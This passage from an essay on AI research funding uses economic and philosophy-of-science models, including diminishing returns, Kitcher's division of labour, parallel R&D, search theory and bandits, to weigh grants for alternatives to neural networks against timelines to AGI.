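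By 2025 the emphasis had narrowed from neural networks to LLMs. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas. The staff starred their eight favourites, all of which concern LLMs or the inner workings of networks, and warned of a high bar for three others. One of the three was the design of more transparent architectures. Applicants there didn't have to match mainstream models, but they were supposed to aim for at least the level of Pythia, a family of small research LLMs, so even this area called for a new kind of language model. A team with a purely symbolic system would have had to apply under "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, another of the three, or from outside the list.

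A high bar is a sensible way to apply the expected-value argument, because a project with a small p can still merit a grant if v or u is large. However, Open Philanthropy said that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and wasn't meant to rank research by importance, so an approach's absence from the list is only weak evidence against that approach.

### A model with diminishing returns

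To compare the next dollar on each approach, a funder needs to assume something about returns. A simple assumption is that each doubling of spending brings the same amount of progress, much as Altman's rule relates a model's intelligence to the logarithm of its resources. Suppose exactly one approach will turn out to matter, and it will be approach i with probability p_i. Suppose also that the stakes V are the same whichever it is. If the field spends x_i on approach i, the value of that spending is

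p_i · V · log(x_i)

and the next dollar is worth the derivative,

p_i · V / x_i

A planner who controlled the whole field's money would move it to wherever the next dollar was worth most until p_i / x_i was equal for every approach. Spending would then be proportional to probability. Since the probabilities add up to one, each approach's best share of the budget equals its probability.

For an invented example, let the world spend $500 billion on the dominant path and $5 billion on all the alternatives together. If the alternatives have a 5% chance of mattering, their next dollar beats a dollar on the dominant path by a factor of

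(0.05 / 5) / (0.95 / 500) ≈ 5.3

The result changes quickly with the probability:

| Chance that an alternative matters | Best budget for alternatives, out of $505bn | Value of their next dollar, compared with one on the dominant path |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50.5bn | 11 times as much |
| 5% | $25.3bn | 5.3 times as much |
| 1% | $5.1bn | about the same |
| 0.5% | $2.5bn | half as much |

Greater confidence in neural networks therefore lowers the best budget for alternatives proportionally. But whether the next dollar should go to alternatives also depends on how much funding they already have. In this example, a 2% chance of success justifies a total budget of about $10 billion, so two people who agree on that chance should still disagree about the next grant if one believes alternatives receive $5 billion and the other believes they receive $50 billion.

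The staff also have to use the probability that fits the proposal. For a world model, that is the chance that AGI will be something other than an LLM, which could be 20% or more, and the spending figure has to include some well-funded start-ups. For the logic machine, the probability and the spending are both far smaller.

The best shares describe the field as a whole, so it would be a mistake for each funder to copy them in its own budget. A foundation with $10 million can hardly affect how much either side receives, so under these assumptions it should put everything where the next dollar is worth most. With a 5% chance for alternatives, that means giving them all $10 million, even though the foundation's staff are 95% sure that neural networks will win. Splitting the money to match their forecast would add $9.5 million to the $500 billion for neural networks.

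### What the spending figures should count

This advice depends heavily on the $500 billion figure, and most of that money buys computing power to serve customers, which does little to bring AGI closer. Suppose only $50 billion of it goes to research, while all of the $5 billion for alternatives does. The break-even probability then rises from 1% to about 9%. At a forecast of 5%, the next dollar spent on alternatives is now worth only about half as much as one spent on neural networks, rather than five times as much.

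Neither figure is quite right. Large training runs should count as research, since scaling is one of the main ways the dominant path improves, and income from customers pays for those runs. Spending on alternatives needs the same scrutiny, because a start-up that builds world models for video games probably spends a good part of its budget on game development rather than research. Anyone who argues that alternatives are neglected because they receive 1% of the money should first check that both figures measure the same thing.

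Funders with a particular aim need to compare spending even more narrowly. A foundation that wants to make AGI safe, for example, would compare spending on safety research for neural networks with spending on safety research for symbolic systems. Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of data centres.

The probabilities also depend more on funding than they do in the model. People who expect neural networks to reach AGI first are partly predicting where investors will put their money. A forecaster might give symbolic AI a 1% chance of getting there first as things stand, and 4% if it were generously funded. If funders use the 1% to justify spending little, they are relying on a forecast that was based on their spending little. This matters a good deal to a government considering a programme worth billions, which could change the odds, but hardly at all to a foundation with $2 million,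 whose grant would leave the chance at about 1%.

### Projects that are too small to work

The logarithm also gives absurd results near zero. As x_i approaches zero, the value of the next dollar, p_i · V / x_i, grows without limit, so the first dollar for any unfunded idea would be worth more than anything else a funder could do, however silly the idea. A better formula replaces log(x_i) with log(1 + x_i / s_i), where s_i is roughly the amount of spending at which returns start to diminish. The next dollar is then worth

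p_i · V / (s_i + x_i)

and the first dollar is worth p_i · V / s_i, which is finite.

In the original example, neural networks have a 95% chance and have already received $500 billion. An unfunded approach with a one-in-a-thousand chance then deserves a first dollar only if s_i is below about $530 million. This favours ideas that are cheap to test. A few mathematicians can make real progress on a new theory of reasoning with a few million dollars. A new kind of network whose advantages appear only at the size of a leading LLM could need billions before anyone learned much, and a one-in-a-thousand chance doesn't justify that.

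Many projects also have a minimum workable budget. The logic team needs its $2 million to build a machine, and with $1 million it might well end up with an unfinished one, worth much less than half as much as a complete one. A foundation that gave alternatives 1% of a $10 million budget would have $100,000 for all of them, enough to employ perhaps one researcher for a year. It would do better to fully fund one team or leave alternatives to other funders.

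### Unequal stakes

The model used the same V for every approach. If V differs, the next dollar spent on approach i is worth p_i · V_i / x_i, so doubling the value of success has the same effect as doubling its probability. An alternative whose success would be three times as valuable would break even at a probability of about 0.33% instead of 1%.

A funder who relies on unequal stakes should defend the multiplier as carefully as the probability, because raising V can make a weak proposal look worth funding. Supporters of such a proposal might say that a symbolic AGI would be far easier to control, and they could be right. But the stakes can also be lower, because nobody would be prepared for an alternative that arrived unexpectedly. V could even be negative for a funder who thinks AGI is coming too fast and that another route would bring it sooner.

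### Choosing among the alternatives

A foundation might accept that alternatives deserve more money and still have no idea which one to support. Oddly, this ignorance does no harm in the simple model. Suppose the 5% chance is spread equally over 50 approaches and the $5 billion is too. Each approach then has a 0.1% chance and $100 million, and

0.001 / 0.1 = 0.05 / 5

so a dollar given to one of them at random is worth as much, on average, as a dollar spread across all 50. The donor will almost certainly pick a loser, but the expected value is unchanged.

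Problems start when a funder chooses worse than a random pick would, which can easily happen. The teams that approach a foundation may be those that better-informed funders have already refused, and an evaluator from outside the field may mistake confidence for competence. Expertise is also scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside Coefficient Giving, reports that the organization has so little capacity to investigate grants that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

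If evaluators' time is scarcer than money, the foundation should compare proposals by their value per hour of assessment. An evaluator who knows LLMs well can judge an LLM proposal quickly, but may need weeks to find out whether a new logic is original or was already tried decades ago. If the unfamiliar proposal takes five times as long to assess for the same size of grant, the extra time cancels its fivefold advantage per dollar. The sensible remedy is to hire or consult someone who knows the field, but a funder making a single $2 million grant may not want to pay for that.

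### Too many theories to choose from

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about a more radical version of this problem. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its donors fund AI safety. Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, accused the movement of staking far too much on the idea that AGI was near.

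Bouchard argued in the discussion that there are at least five proposed routes to AGI, and that the research Coefficient Giving funds is probably relevant to at most one. The number of possible theories could be a hundred, a million or infinite. A safety technique designed around the wrong theory might be useless, or might even make a harmless AGI dangerous. Bouchard compared this to having $10 billion to stop the universe from ending for some unknown reason in fundamental physics. String theory alone has something like 10⁵⁰⁰ variants, and many physicists doubt all of them. Nobody could prepare for each one, so the money would go to basic physics, much of which is already funded. On this view, preparing for AGI also means doing basic science.

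David Mathers, another forum regular, asked what was supposed to follow (*All of David Mathers's Comments + Replies*). He argued that if the aim is to understand AI better in general, experiments on current models should teach us something useful. If current models are too different from any future AGI for that, it isn't clear why basic science done now would help either. Mathers also thought Bouchard was switching between saying that nobody knows when AGI will come, so ordinary science is the best preparation, and saying that AGI is known to be far away, so there is no need to prepare.

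Bouchard is right that research can be wasted when it depends on the wrong design. Bouchard argues, for example, that a hundred or a thousand times more work on symbolic AI thirty years ago would probably have taught us little about AGI today. This warning applies to anyone who funds safety research on LLMs, and even more to the foundation with the logic machine.

The number of theories is a much weaker argument, because it doesn't show how likely each one is. A race with a thousand horses can still have a favourite at even odds. Bouchard once supposed that the right theory might fit into 100 bits and calculated that this allows 10,000 theories. The correct figure is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but the larger number doesn't help the argument. Nearly all of those theories would be nonsense, which a funder can ignore. The objection would work only if the probability were spread fairly evenly over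 so many approaches that a funder couldn't afford to cover much of it.

An even spread is less plausible than the comparison with string theory makes it look. Physicists have no experiment that picks out the right variant, whereas AI researchers can build a system on each approach and test it. Neural networks now do a large share of cognitive work, and no purely symbolic system comes close. The history of LLMs also shows fairly well that developers don't need a correct theory of the mind to build something that works.

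In the same discussion, Bouchard recalled using this kind of evidence around 2016, telling people that MIRI would get nowhere with symbolic AI because machine learning was already working far better in practice. Bouchard judged which approach deserved support long before anyone knew how AGI would work, and that judgement has held up well. Bouchard could presumably rank several approaches now in the same way.

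Funders of basic science face this choice too. They decide which physicists get the $10 billion by judging which theories and experiments look most promising, because without ranking theories they could only hand out the money by lottery.

Mathers's question exposes this gap, but it doesn't show that the existing grants are worth their cost. A critic can be right that money is going to the wrong place without knowing where it should go instead. Mathers gave a reason to expect some benefit from studying current models, but that doesn't justify spending nearly the whole budget on it. A funder would still have to compare what another dollar would achieve there with what it would achieve elsewhere.

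Bouchard also gave an argument that doesn't depend on the number of theories. Research on making AGI safe should become more productive as people learn how to build AGI, so donors should wait. Bouchard thought a $1 million grant made in five to fifteen years might produce more useful knowledge than the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money supports Coefficient Giving, would produce now. If so, a donor should save the money and give almost nothing to either side, including the logic machine.

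Waiting makes sense only if AGI is very unlikely to arrive in the meantime. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within a decade at much less than 0.05% in December 2025, and at much less than 0.01% by February 2026. Such confidence was hard to justify then and is harder to justify now. Bouchard listed an LLM independently finding correct new ideas in science as some of the evidence that would most strongly change that view. Bouchard said mathematics wasn't on the list, but LLMs have since solved open problems in theoretical physics as well.

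Other participants were closer to the expected-value argument. One commenter, Mjreard, thought that a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade was enough to justify the movement's spending. Mjreard would have wanted a bigger movement to hedge more, but considered it reasonable for a few hundred people with a few hundred million dollars a year to concentrate on one neglected problem. Arepo replied that 10% isn't enough by itself, because the answer also depends on how likely such AI is in later decades and on what the money could do against other catastrophes. Arepo is right, because justifying a budget requires comparing it with other uses of the money.

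In the comments on Bouchard's post, the philosopher Richard Chappell asked whether it assumed that people should plan only for the most likely future and ignore less likely ones with higher stakes. Bouchard said it did not. Chappell was thinking of people who dismiss the risk from AI, but a foundation would make the same mistake if it were 95% sure that neural networks would reach AGI first and refused to fund any alternative for that reason alone.

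## Why a research community might spread its bets

The case for funding an approach that will probably lose also applies to research communities. Philosophers and economists have asked how a community should divide its researchers between a favoured method and its rivals, and whether researchers who each choose sensibly will reach that division without coordination.

### A hundred researchers and two methods

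In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses it. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and it turned out to be broadly right. Kitcher, a philosopher of science, thinks geology was better off for their stubbornness, even if the evidence of the time was against them. He takes a similar view of Joseph Priestley, who defended the phlogiston theory of burning after nearly every other chemist had given it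 up. Priestley was wrong, but one man's persistence did chemistry very little harm.

To see when a community should divide, let p be the chance that a method can solve the problem at all, and let n people work on it. In the simpler of Kitcher's two models, the method succeeds with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn))

The first few researchers raise the probability most, and it levels off at p as more join. k measures how quickly the probability rises as researchers join. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the two methods can work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two probabilities.

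Now let 100 researchers choose between a favourite with a 90% chance of being the right method and a rival with a 10% chance. With N researchers in all, the best number to put on the favourite is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If k is 0.05, this comes to 72, leaving 28 for the rival. If k is 0.02, it comes to about 105, more than the 100 people available, so everyone should join the favourite.

| Speed of response | Chance of success with all 100 on the favourite | Chance with 72 on the favourite and 28 on the rival |
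|---|---|---|
| k = 0.05 | 89.4% | 95.1% |
| k = 0.02 | 77.8% | 73.0% |

The odds on the two methods are the same in both rows, but the hundredth researcher on the favourite adds a different amount in each. At k = 0.05, that researcher adds only 0.03 percentage points, while the first researcher on the rival would add 0.49. At k = 0.02, the favourite is still short of researchers, so its hundredth adds 0.25 points, while the rival's first would add 0.20. Diversity helps here only once diminishing returns on the favourite have set in.

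The logarithmic budget model would have given the rival 10 researchers in either case, because it makes the first dollar for any approach enormously valuable. Under Kitcher's stricter model, nobody should leave the favourite until the unrealized fraction of its chance, with everyone working on it, falls below p₂/p₁, the rival's chance divided by the favourite's. That threshold is about 11% at odds of 90 to 10 and about 1% at odds of 99 to 1. At the longer odds, almost all of the favourite's chance must be realized before even one person should work on anything else.

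Whether neural network research is close to saturation depends on what the field wants. If it only wants somebody to reach AGI eventually, the research could be close, because the money already committed is probably enough to find out whether networks can do it, and another thousand researchers would hardly change the answer. If the field wants AGI a year sooner, extra work on networks is still useful.

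Kitcher has a separate model for choosing between theories, where people who develop a false theory waste their effort. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the two theories are true, and p the chance that a true theory overcomes its current difficulties once enough people work on it. The community gains u₁ if everyone has backed the true theory and loses u₁ if everyone has backed the false one. It gains a smaller amount u₂ if it divides and one theory clearly wins. Dividing is then better when

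p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

At 51 to 49, the right-hand side is only 2% of u₁, so dividing is nearly always better. At 90 to 10, it is 80% of u₁, and dividing is better only if p is high and u₂ is nearly as large as u₁. Kitcher had close contests in mind, but deep learning is well ahead of purely symbolic AI.

### What ambition and competition do

Kitcher's chemists go wrong because each ignores what the others are doing. He suggests that less noble motives, such as wanting to win a prize, could correct this. Suppose everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize. An ambitious researcher may then prefer a method that is less likely to succeed but has fewer competitors. If each method's chance of success rises quickly as researchers join it, the community settles at about 90 researchers on the favourite and 10 on the rival, which is far better than all 100 on the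 favourite.

This correction is weakest when one approach is much more likely to succeed than the other. At k = 0.05, a researcher who stays on the favourite with the other 99 has about a 0.9% chance of the prize, and the first to switch to the rival would have about 0.5%. So nobody switches, although the community would do best with 28 people on the rival. The response would have to be nearly twice as fast before even one person gained by switching.

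One person has even less incentive to switch to a rival method that achieves almost nothing until enough people work on it. Suppose the rival needs eight people to reach its full 10% chance of success. Under Kitcher's formula for such methods, someone who switched alone would have a 0.4% chance of the prize, less than half their chance if they stayed, but eight people who switched together would have a 1.25% chance each. Kitcher therefore sees some value in laboratory directors who can move a whole staff at once. A grant that pays for a complete team has the same effect.

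Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, find that under fairly general conditions, competing firms choose research projects that are more alike than is best for society. They start from the fact that society gains little when a second team makes the same discovery, while the teams care a great deal about which of them makes it first. In their model, two firms choose from a range of projects, and more similar projects are more likely to succeed or fail together.

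A small example shows why. Two companies compete for $1 billion. The usual method works with 50% probability, and if both companies use it they succeed or fail together and share the money. An unusual method works with 30% probability, independently of the usual one. If both use the usual method, each expects $250 million. A company that switched would expect

0.3 × (0.5 × $1 billion + 0.5 × $500 million) = $225 million

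so it doesn't switch. But if it did, the chance that somebody succeeds would rise from 50% to 65%. The benefit would go to its competitor, whose expected winnings would rise from $250 million to $425 million.

Kitcher's prize-seekers spread out and these companies cluster, but the two results are compatible because ambition can produce some diversity and still produce too little. Kitcher finds that ambitious researchers do better than high-minded ones who all join the favourite, while Dasgupta and Maskin find that competitors do worse than an ideal planner.

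Dasgupta and Maskin also find that competitors spend too much and, in many cases, take too much risk, because coming a close second earns so little. So their argument isn't that companies are timid, since frontier AI companies could take reckless risks and still all bet on the same approach.

When returns increase with scale, one big project achieves more than several small ones, and society should run only the big one. This exception matters for LLMs because a model trained with ten units of computing power is usually more capable than any of ten models trained with one unit each. A company that diverts a tenth of its computing power to an alternative is certain to lose some capability.

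### Technologies that cannot earn money yet

The economist Daron Acemoglu identified another reason for companies to neglect alternatives. Kortum (2012), *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, explains it with electric cars. Inventors had little reason to improve electric cars while few people bought them, because by the time the cars sold well, somebody else's improvement would have replaced theirs. An improvement was worth more to society than to its inventor, since later inventors could build on it after it had stopped earning the first inventor money.

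Kortum's simplified version of the model gives a test for when companies will work on an alternative at all. Let h be the chance each year that the alternative becomes the mainstream technology, r the annual discount rate, and z the number of times easier it is to make advances in the alternative, because fewer people have looked there. Companies do some research on it only if

(z − 1)·h > r

With a 10% discount rate and a 5% yearly chance of a changeover, companies research the alternative only if advances in it are more than three times as easy as advances in the current technology. If they are four times as easy, and a typical technology has an innovation every five years, companies devote about 6% of their research to the alternative. A planner who cared about the long run would devote all of it. The model is very simple and this result is extreme, but it shows how far private and social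 incentives can differ.

However, the planner should use the same inequality to decide whether to work on the alternative. If the yearly chance of a changeover is only 1%, advances in the alternative have to be eleven times as easy before either companies or the planner should work on it. People who cite this market failure to support an alternative to neural networks therefore need to think that a changeover is reasonably likely. The argument is fairly strong for world models and weak for the foundation's logic machine.

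A wide gap between technologies discourages researchers from starting work on the one that is behind. *Transition to Clean Technology*, by Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, models competition between clean and dirty technologies. When the dirty one starts ahead, researchers on the clean one need several advances to catch up. Subsidies can help, though the transition is usually slow. Funding clean energy is easier to justify because everyone can see the harm the dirty technology does. Supporters of an alternative to neural networks have to show that it would bring a comparable benefit.

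Kortum doubts that fear of later competitors holds alternatives back. He suspects that electric cars were slow to improve because too few good people worked on batteries. A larger group would have learned from one another and attracted more researchers. If he is right, giving a little money to each of many unpopular approaches will mostly produce isolated teams, so a funder should instead build up one community until it can sustain itself.

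### Ten bets that fail together

Adding projects helps much less if they all depend on the same assumption. Suppose ten teams each have a 50% chance of success, but all ten rely on an idea that has a 60% chance of being right. If the idea is right, each team succeeds with probability 5/6, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

0.6 × (1 − (1/6)¹⁰) ≈ 60%

Two teams with entirely separate ideas, each with the same 50% chance, do better:

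1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

A hundred more teams of the first kind wouldn't help, because they can't raise the total above 60%. The best hedge is a pair of ideas of which exactly one must be right, since pursuing both guarantees success. Dasgupta and Maskin note that basic research sometimes offers such pairs.

Many alternatives to LLMs are correlated in this way, since new training methods, world models and most hybrids all rely on deep learning. Projects can also share a source of funding. If they all depend on venture capital raised during an AI boom, a crash could end them together even if their methods have nothing in common.

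An alternative raises the overall chance of reaching AGI by the chance that the favourite fails, multiplied by the chance that the alternative succeeds in that case. It would therefore be a mistake to choose projects only for their independence from the favourite. Suppose deep learning has a 5% chance of failing, and symbolic AI has a 20% chance of succeeding if it does. Symbolic AI then adds one percentage point. If LLMs have a 30% chance of falling short, and world models have a 50% chance of succeeding in that case, world models add 15 points, even though they share most of their assumptions with LLMs. World models may still be the worse choice for a grant if private investors will fund them anyway.

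### Trying methods side by side or in turn

Funding several designs at once can also save money when nobody knows which is best but an early test would reveal it. Nelson (1959) made this argument for the US Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. His case for parallel projects was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which approach would work, and could build prototypes for much less than the whole system would cost.

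In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), the economist F. M. Scherer reviews the example in Nelson's 1961 paper. The Air Force wants a new fighter plane. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it reveals a poor design, which still works but needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and finish the best. Nelson supposed that each month of delay costs the Air Force another $1 million.

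| Prototypes built at once | Expected development cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. If delay matters too, building three is best, and a fourth costs more than it saves.

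Scherer objects that Nelson left out an obvious option: build one prototype, see how it turns out, and build another only if the first is poor. With up to three prototypes built in turn, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than for any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. This plan is better than building two or three at once if delay costs less than about $500,000 a month, but worse if delay costs $1 million a month. The more delay costs, the stronger the case for funding several ideas at once instead of one after another.

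The US authorities were in an extreme hurry to build the atomic bomb. Scherer reports that they initially backed five ways of producing the material for it, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. Experts changed their ranking of the five several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

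All of these savings come from learning something early. A small test of a new reasoning system might show whether it can handle problems that older ones could not, while testing a new kind of neural network may be far more expensive. Nelson's argument therefore supports funding the logic team more strongly than it supports funding many teams whose methods are far more likely to succeed.

### When to test the long shot first

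In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) showed that when a funder can test only one option at a time, starting with the best one can be a mistake. In his example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and has two candidates, alpha and omega. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one year, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years, and saves 240 with 20% probability and nothing otherwise. The interest rate is 10% a year.

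Starting with omega is worth slightly more than starting with alpha, even though alpha looks better in every ordinary respect. Developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7, but a plan that starts with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha. If omega works, the company never has to pay for alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available.

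Weitzman's general rule gives every untested option a score, equal to the guaranteed prize that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying for the test. The searcher tests the option with the highest score first and stops once the best result so far beats every remaining option's score. Omega scores about 58 and alpha about 56. An option's score doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below that score are, because a searcher who gets one can move on. Very good outcomes raise the score, which is why long shots can come first.

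For an option that either yields a prize R with probability p or yields nothing, with a test that costs c and takes no time, the score is

R − c/p

If AGI is worth the same whichever method produces it, R is the same for every method, and the rule is to start with the method that has the highest chance of success per dollar. Suppose neural networks have a 95% chance and need $500 billion for a full test. A method with a 1% chance should come first if its full test costs less than about $5.3 billion. The logic team's $2 million would not buy a full test of symbolic AI, since a failure would show only that one team's design didn't work.

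Weitzman acknowledged that his rule assumes the searcher tests one option at a time, learns nothing about one option from another, and has no deadline. AI research breaks all three assumptions. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, adds that the best order for testing options can change if the searcher can adopt one without testing it.

### Settling on an answer too early

The discussion so far has assumed that researchers know their odds, which real researchers never do. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, a paper by the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, instead treats possible approaches as points in an unmapped landscape. Some approaches are more rewarding than others, and scientists learn which by exploring. If they all start in the same place, they may never find the most rewarding ones.

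Sharing results can make a research community more likely to abandon the better option too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who try whichever of two options looks better and revise their opinions as results come in. If everyone sees every result, unlucky early results can lead the whole community to drop the better option, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020) illustrates this with doctors and a new treatment.

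Suppose an old treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one works for 60%, though nobody knows this yet. In a trial on ten patients, the new treatment has about a one-in-six chance of helping four or fewer. If ten hospitals all act on the first trial they hear about, there is a one-in-six chance that they all abandon the better treatment. If each hospital runs its own trial first, they will all abandon it only if all ten trials go badly. Zollman concluded that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

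*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) found that the benefit of reduced communication in these simulations often disappeared when their parameters changed. The benefit appears when the better option is hard to tell from the worse. The paper calls reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation" for real scientists.

AI researchers face both kinds of problem. Neural networks are now so far ahead of purely symbolic systems that researchers can compare the two fairly without hiding results from each other. But two new training methods may differ so little at small scale that the field drops the better one after a few disappointing experiments. Even then, secrecy would be a poor remedy. Zollman found that scientists with strong initial opinions could also keep a community exploring alternatives, and a funder can get much the same effect by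 paying a few believers in an unpopular method to keep testing it and publish their results.

### Keeping something in reserve

The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* argues for diversity in AI research partly on grounds of resilience. It compares a field with a single method to a farm with a single crop. If people discover a serious defect in the method, they need another they can adopt quickly. Its example is the combustion engine, which the world came to depend on before climate change made that dependence a problem.

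The value of keeping a research community in reserve depends on how much time it would save. Suppose there is a 5% chance that neural networks turn out to have a defect nobody can repair, and that a surviving community of symbolic researchers would shorten the recovery by five years. Keeping that community would then save three months on average. This could be worth a lot if it takes only a few hundred people to preserve the skills and train students. It would be worth less if LLMs that fell short of AGI could still help newcomers rebuild the field from its old papers.

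The OECD also argues that alternatives supply ideas for the dominant path. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with traditional tree search. This benefit applies even for a funder who is certain that neural networks will reach AGI first. AAAI's report has a chapter on the diversity of research approaches, and its chapter on reasoning gives an example of this benefit. AAAI acknowledges that symbolic solvers are out of fashion, but engineers use them to verify computer chips and to check how well neural networks withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. In AAAI's survey, 76.9% of those who answered the questions on reasoning considered integrating learning with reasoning very important.

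Other supporters of diversity appeal to history. The Computing Community Consortium (2025) quotes David Jensen, who credits every advance in AI to people willing to explore "ideas that didn't fit the dominant paradigm". This somewhat overstates the role of outsiders. People working within the dominant paradigm produced the reasoning models of 2024 and the proofs of 2026, and looking only at outsiders who succeeded ignores how many failed.

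The OECD essay, written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, is more cautious. It acknowledges that concentrating on deep learning may just have kept researchers out of dead ends, and that nobody has measured how much resilience or creativity the field has lost. Deep learning's record since then makes it more plausible that the concentration was efficient, but doesn't rule out a defect that nobody has discovered yet.

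### From a diverse field to a single grant

Every argument for diversity so far needs a probability for each alternative, but people often give one for all the alternatives together. Kitcher's example shows how this can mislead. With k at 0.05, a single rival with a 10% chance should get 28 of the 100 researchers. If the 10% is instead split evenly among ten rivals, the best division puts about 91 people on the favourite and fewer than one on each rival. If a rival also needs eight people before it can achieve much, most of the roughly nine people working on rivals will achieve little.

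A funder can believe that the field is too narrow and still be right to reject nearly every unusual proposal. The argument that AI needs more diversity supports the logic machine, program search, and a method with no chance of working equally well. The logic team has to show that its own method has a real chance, that a small amount of money would advance it, and that it would work in cases where neural networks fail.

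The foundation could also change the grant. Suppose the team can find out in one year, for $500,000, whether its design copes with the problems that defeated earlier logic machines, and has a 10% chance of a good result. If the foundation pays the other $1.5 million only after a good result, its expected cost is

$500,000 + 0.1 × $1.5 million = $650,000

A foundation could start three teams with different methods for the expected price of one full grant. That works only if the first year produces a result that could persuade the foundation to stop funding a team, and the foundation should agree with each team on what that result would be before it pays anything.

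## What changes if advanced AI is expected soon

The foundation's staff expect AGI within about five years, and the logic team wants four years for its project. A speculative project needs time to succeed and then more time to repay its cost, so the staff have to consider when AGI might arrive as well as how likely each approach is to succeed.

### Exploring with little time left

Mathematicians study this problem with the multi-armed bandit, in which someone chooses again and again between options whose payoffs they don't know. The name comes from slot machines, but *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) uses the example of a restaurant where some dishes are familiar and others are new. Suppose a diner's usual dish is a 7 out of 10, and a new one has a 20% chance of being a 9 and is otherwise a 4. The new dish averages 5, so trying it costs two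 points tonight. If it turns out to be a 9, the diner gains two points at every later meal. Trying it pays only if

0.2 × 2 × (number of later meals) > 2

which means more than five later meals. A regular customer should try the new dish and a tourist should not.

One standard strategy for bandits gives every option a score, made up of its average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for options the player has rarely tried. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) adapts this strategy to short games by multiplying the bonus by a factor γ:

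score of option i = average reward + γ · √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

n is the number of choices so far, and nᵢ is the number of times the player chose option i. γ falls steadily from 1 at the first choice to 0 at the last, when new information can no longer improve a later choice. The adapted strategy did slightly better than the original in the paper's short games.

Exploration can lead to better choices but too late to make up for the rewards lost while exploring. In the simulations in *Regression Oracles and Exploration Strategies for Short-Horizon Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), some strategies had to try every option four times at the start of a 70-step run. These strategies generally earned more than the others near the end, but their average reward over the whole run was generally no better, and often worse.

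Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, explain why a player might rationally accept some risk of settling on the wrong option. With T choices in all, that risk costs roughly

T × (chance of settling on the wrong option) × (loss per choice)

The total gain from exploring is large over a long game and small over a short one, while the losses from exploring come early in both. In experiments, well-tuned rules that nearly always chose the option that looked best matched or beat the leading alternatives.

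Research also involves a delay before the first payoff. Suppose a project costs 1 unit of money and has a 5% chance of success. If it succeeds, it yields 10 units a year, starting after five years and ending when AGI makes its product obsolete. If AGI is H years away, and H is at least five, the expected return is

0.05 × 10 × (H − 5)

which exceeds the cost only if H is more than seven.

| Years until AGI | Expected return | Return minus cost |
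|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | +6.5 |

Two funders who agree about the science can therefore still disagree about the grant if one expects AGI in five years and the other in ten.

The example assumes that AGI ends the payoff. This is reasonable for a logic machine whose work a neural network would take over, but not for research whose results would still be useful in building or controlling the network. If the project in the example took three years to pay off instead of five, it would break even with five years left before AGI.

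### How long until the next big idea

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a new paradigm could arrive about as soon as LLM enthusiasts expect AGI, so short timelines may still leave room for one. He is answering people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. His estimates use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected remaining wait for something equals the time already passed. In May 2026 the transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning was sixteen. Alexander therefore expects another advance as large as the transformer in about nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. He expects one as large as deep learning in sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within about five.

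They follow from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. Let u be the fraction of the gap that has passed, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If T years have passed, the whole gap lasts T/u years. The remaining wait is longer than t years if T/u is greater than T + t, or in other words if u is less than T/(T + t). So

P(wait > t) = T / (T + t)

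This probability is one half when t equals T, which gives medians of nine years for the transformer and sixteen for deep learning. It is three quarters when t is a third of T, which leaves a 25% chance within 3 years for the transformer and within 5.3 years for deep learning.

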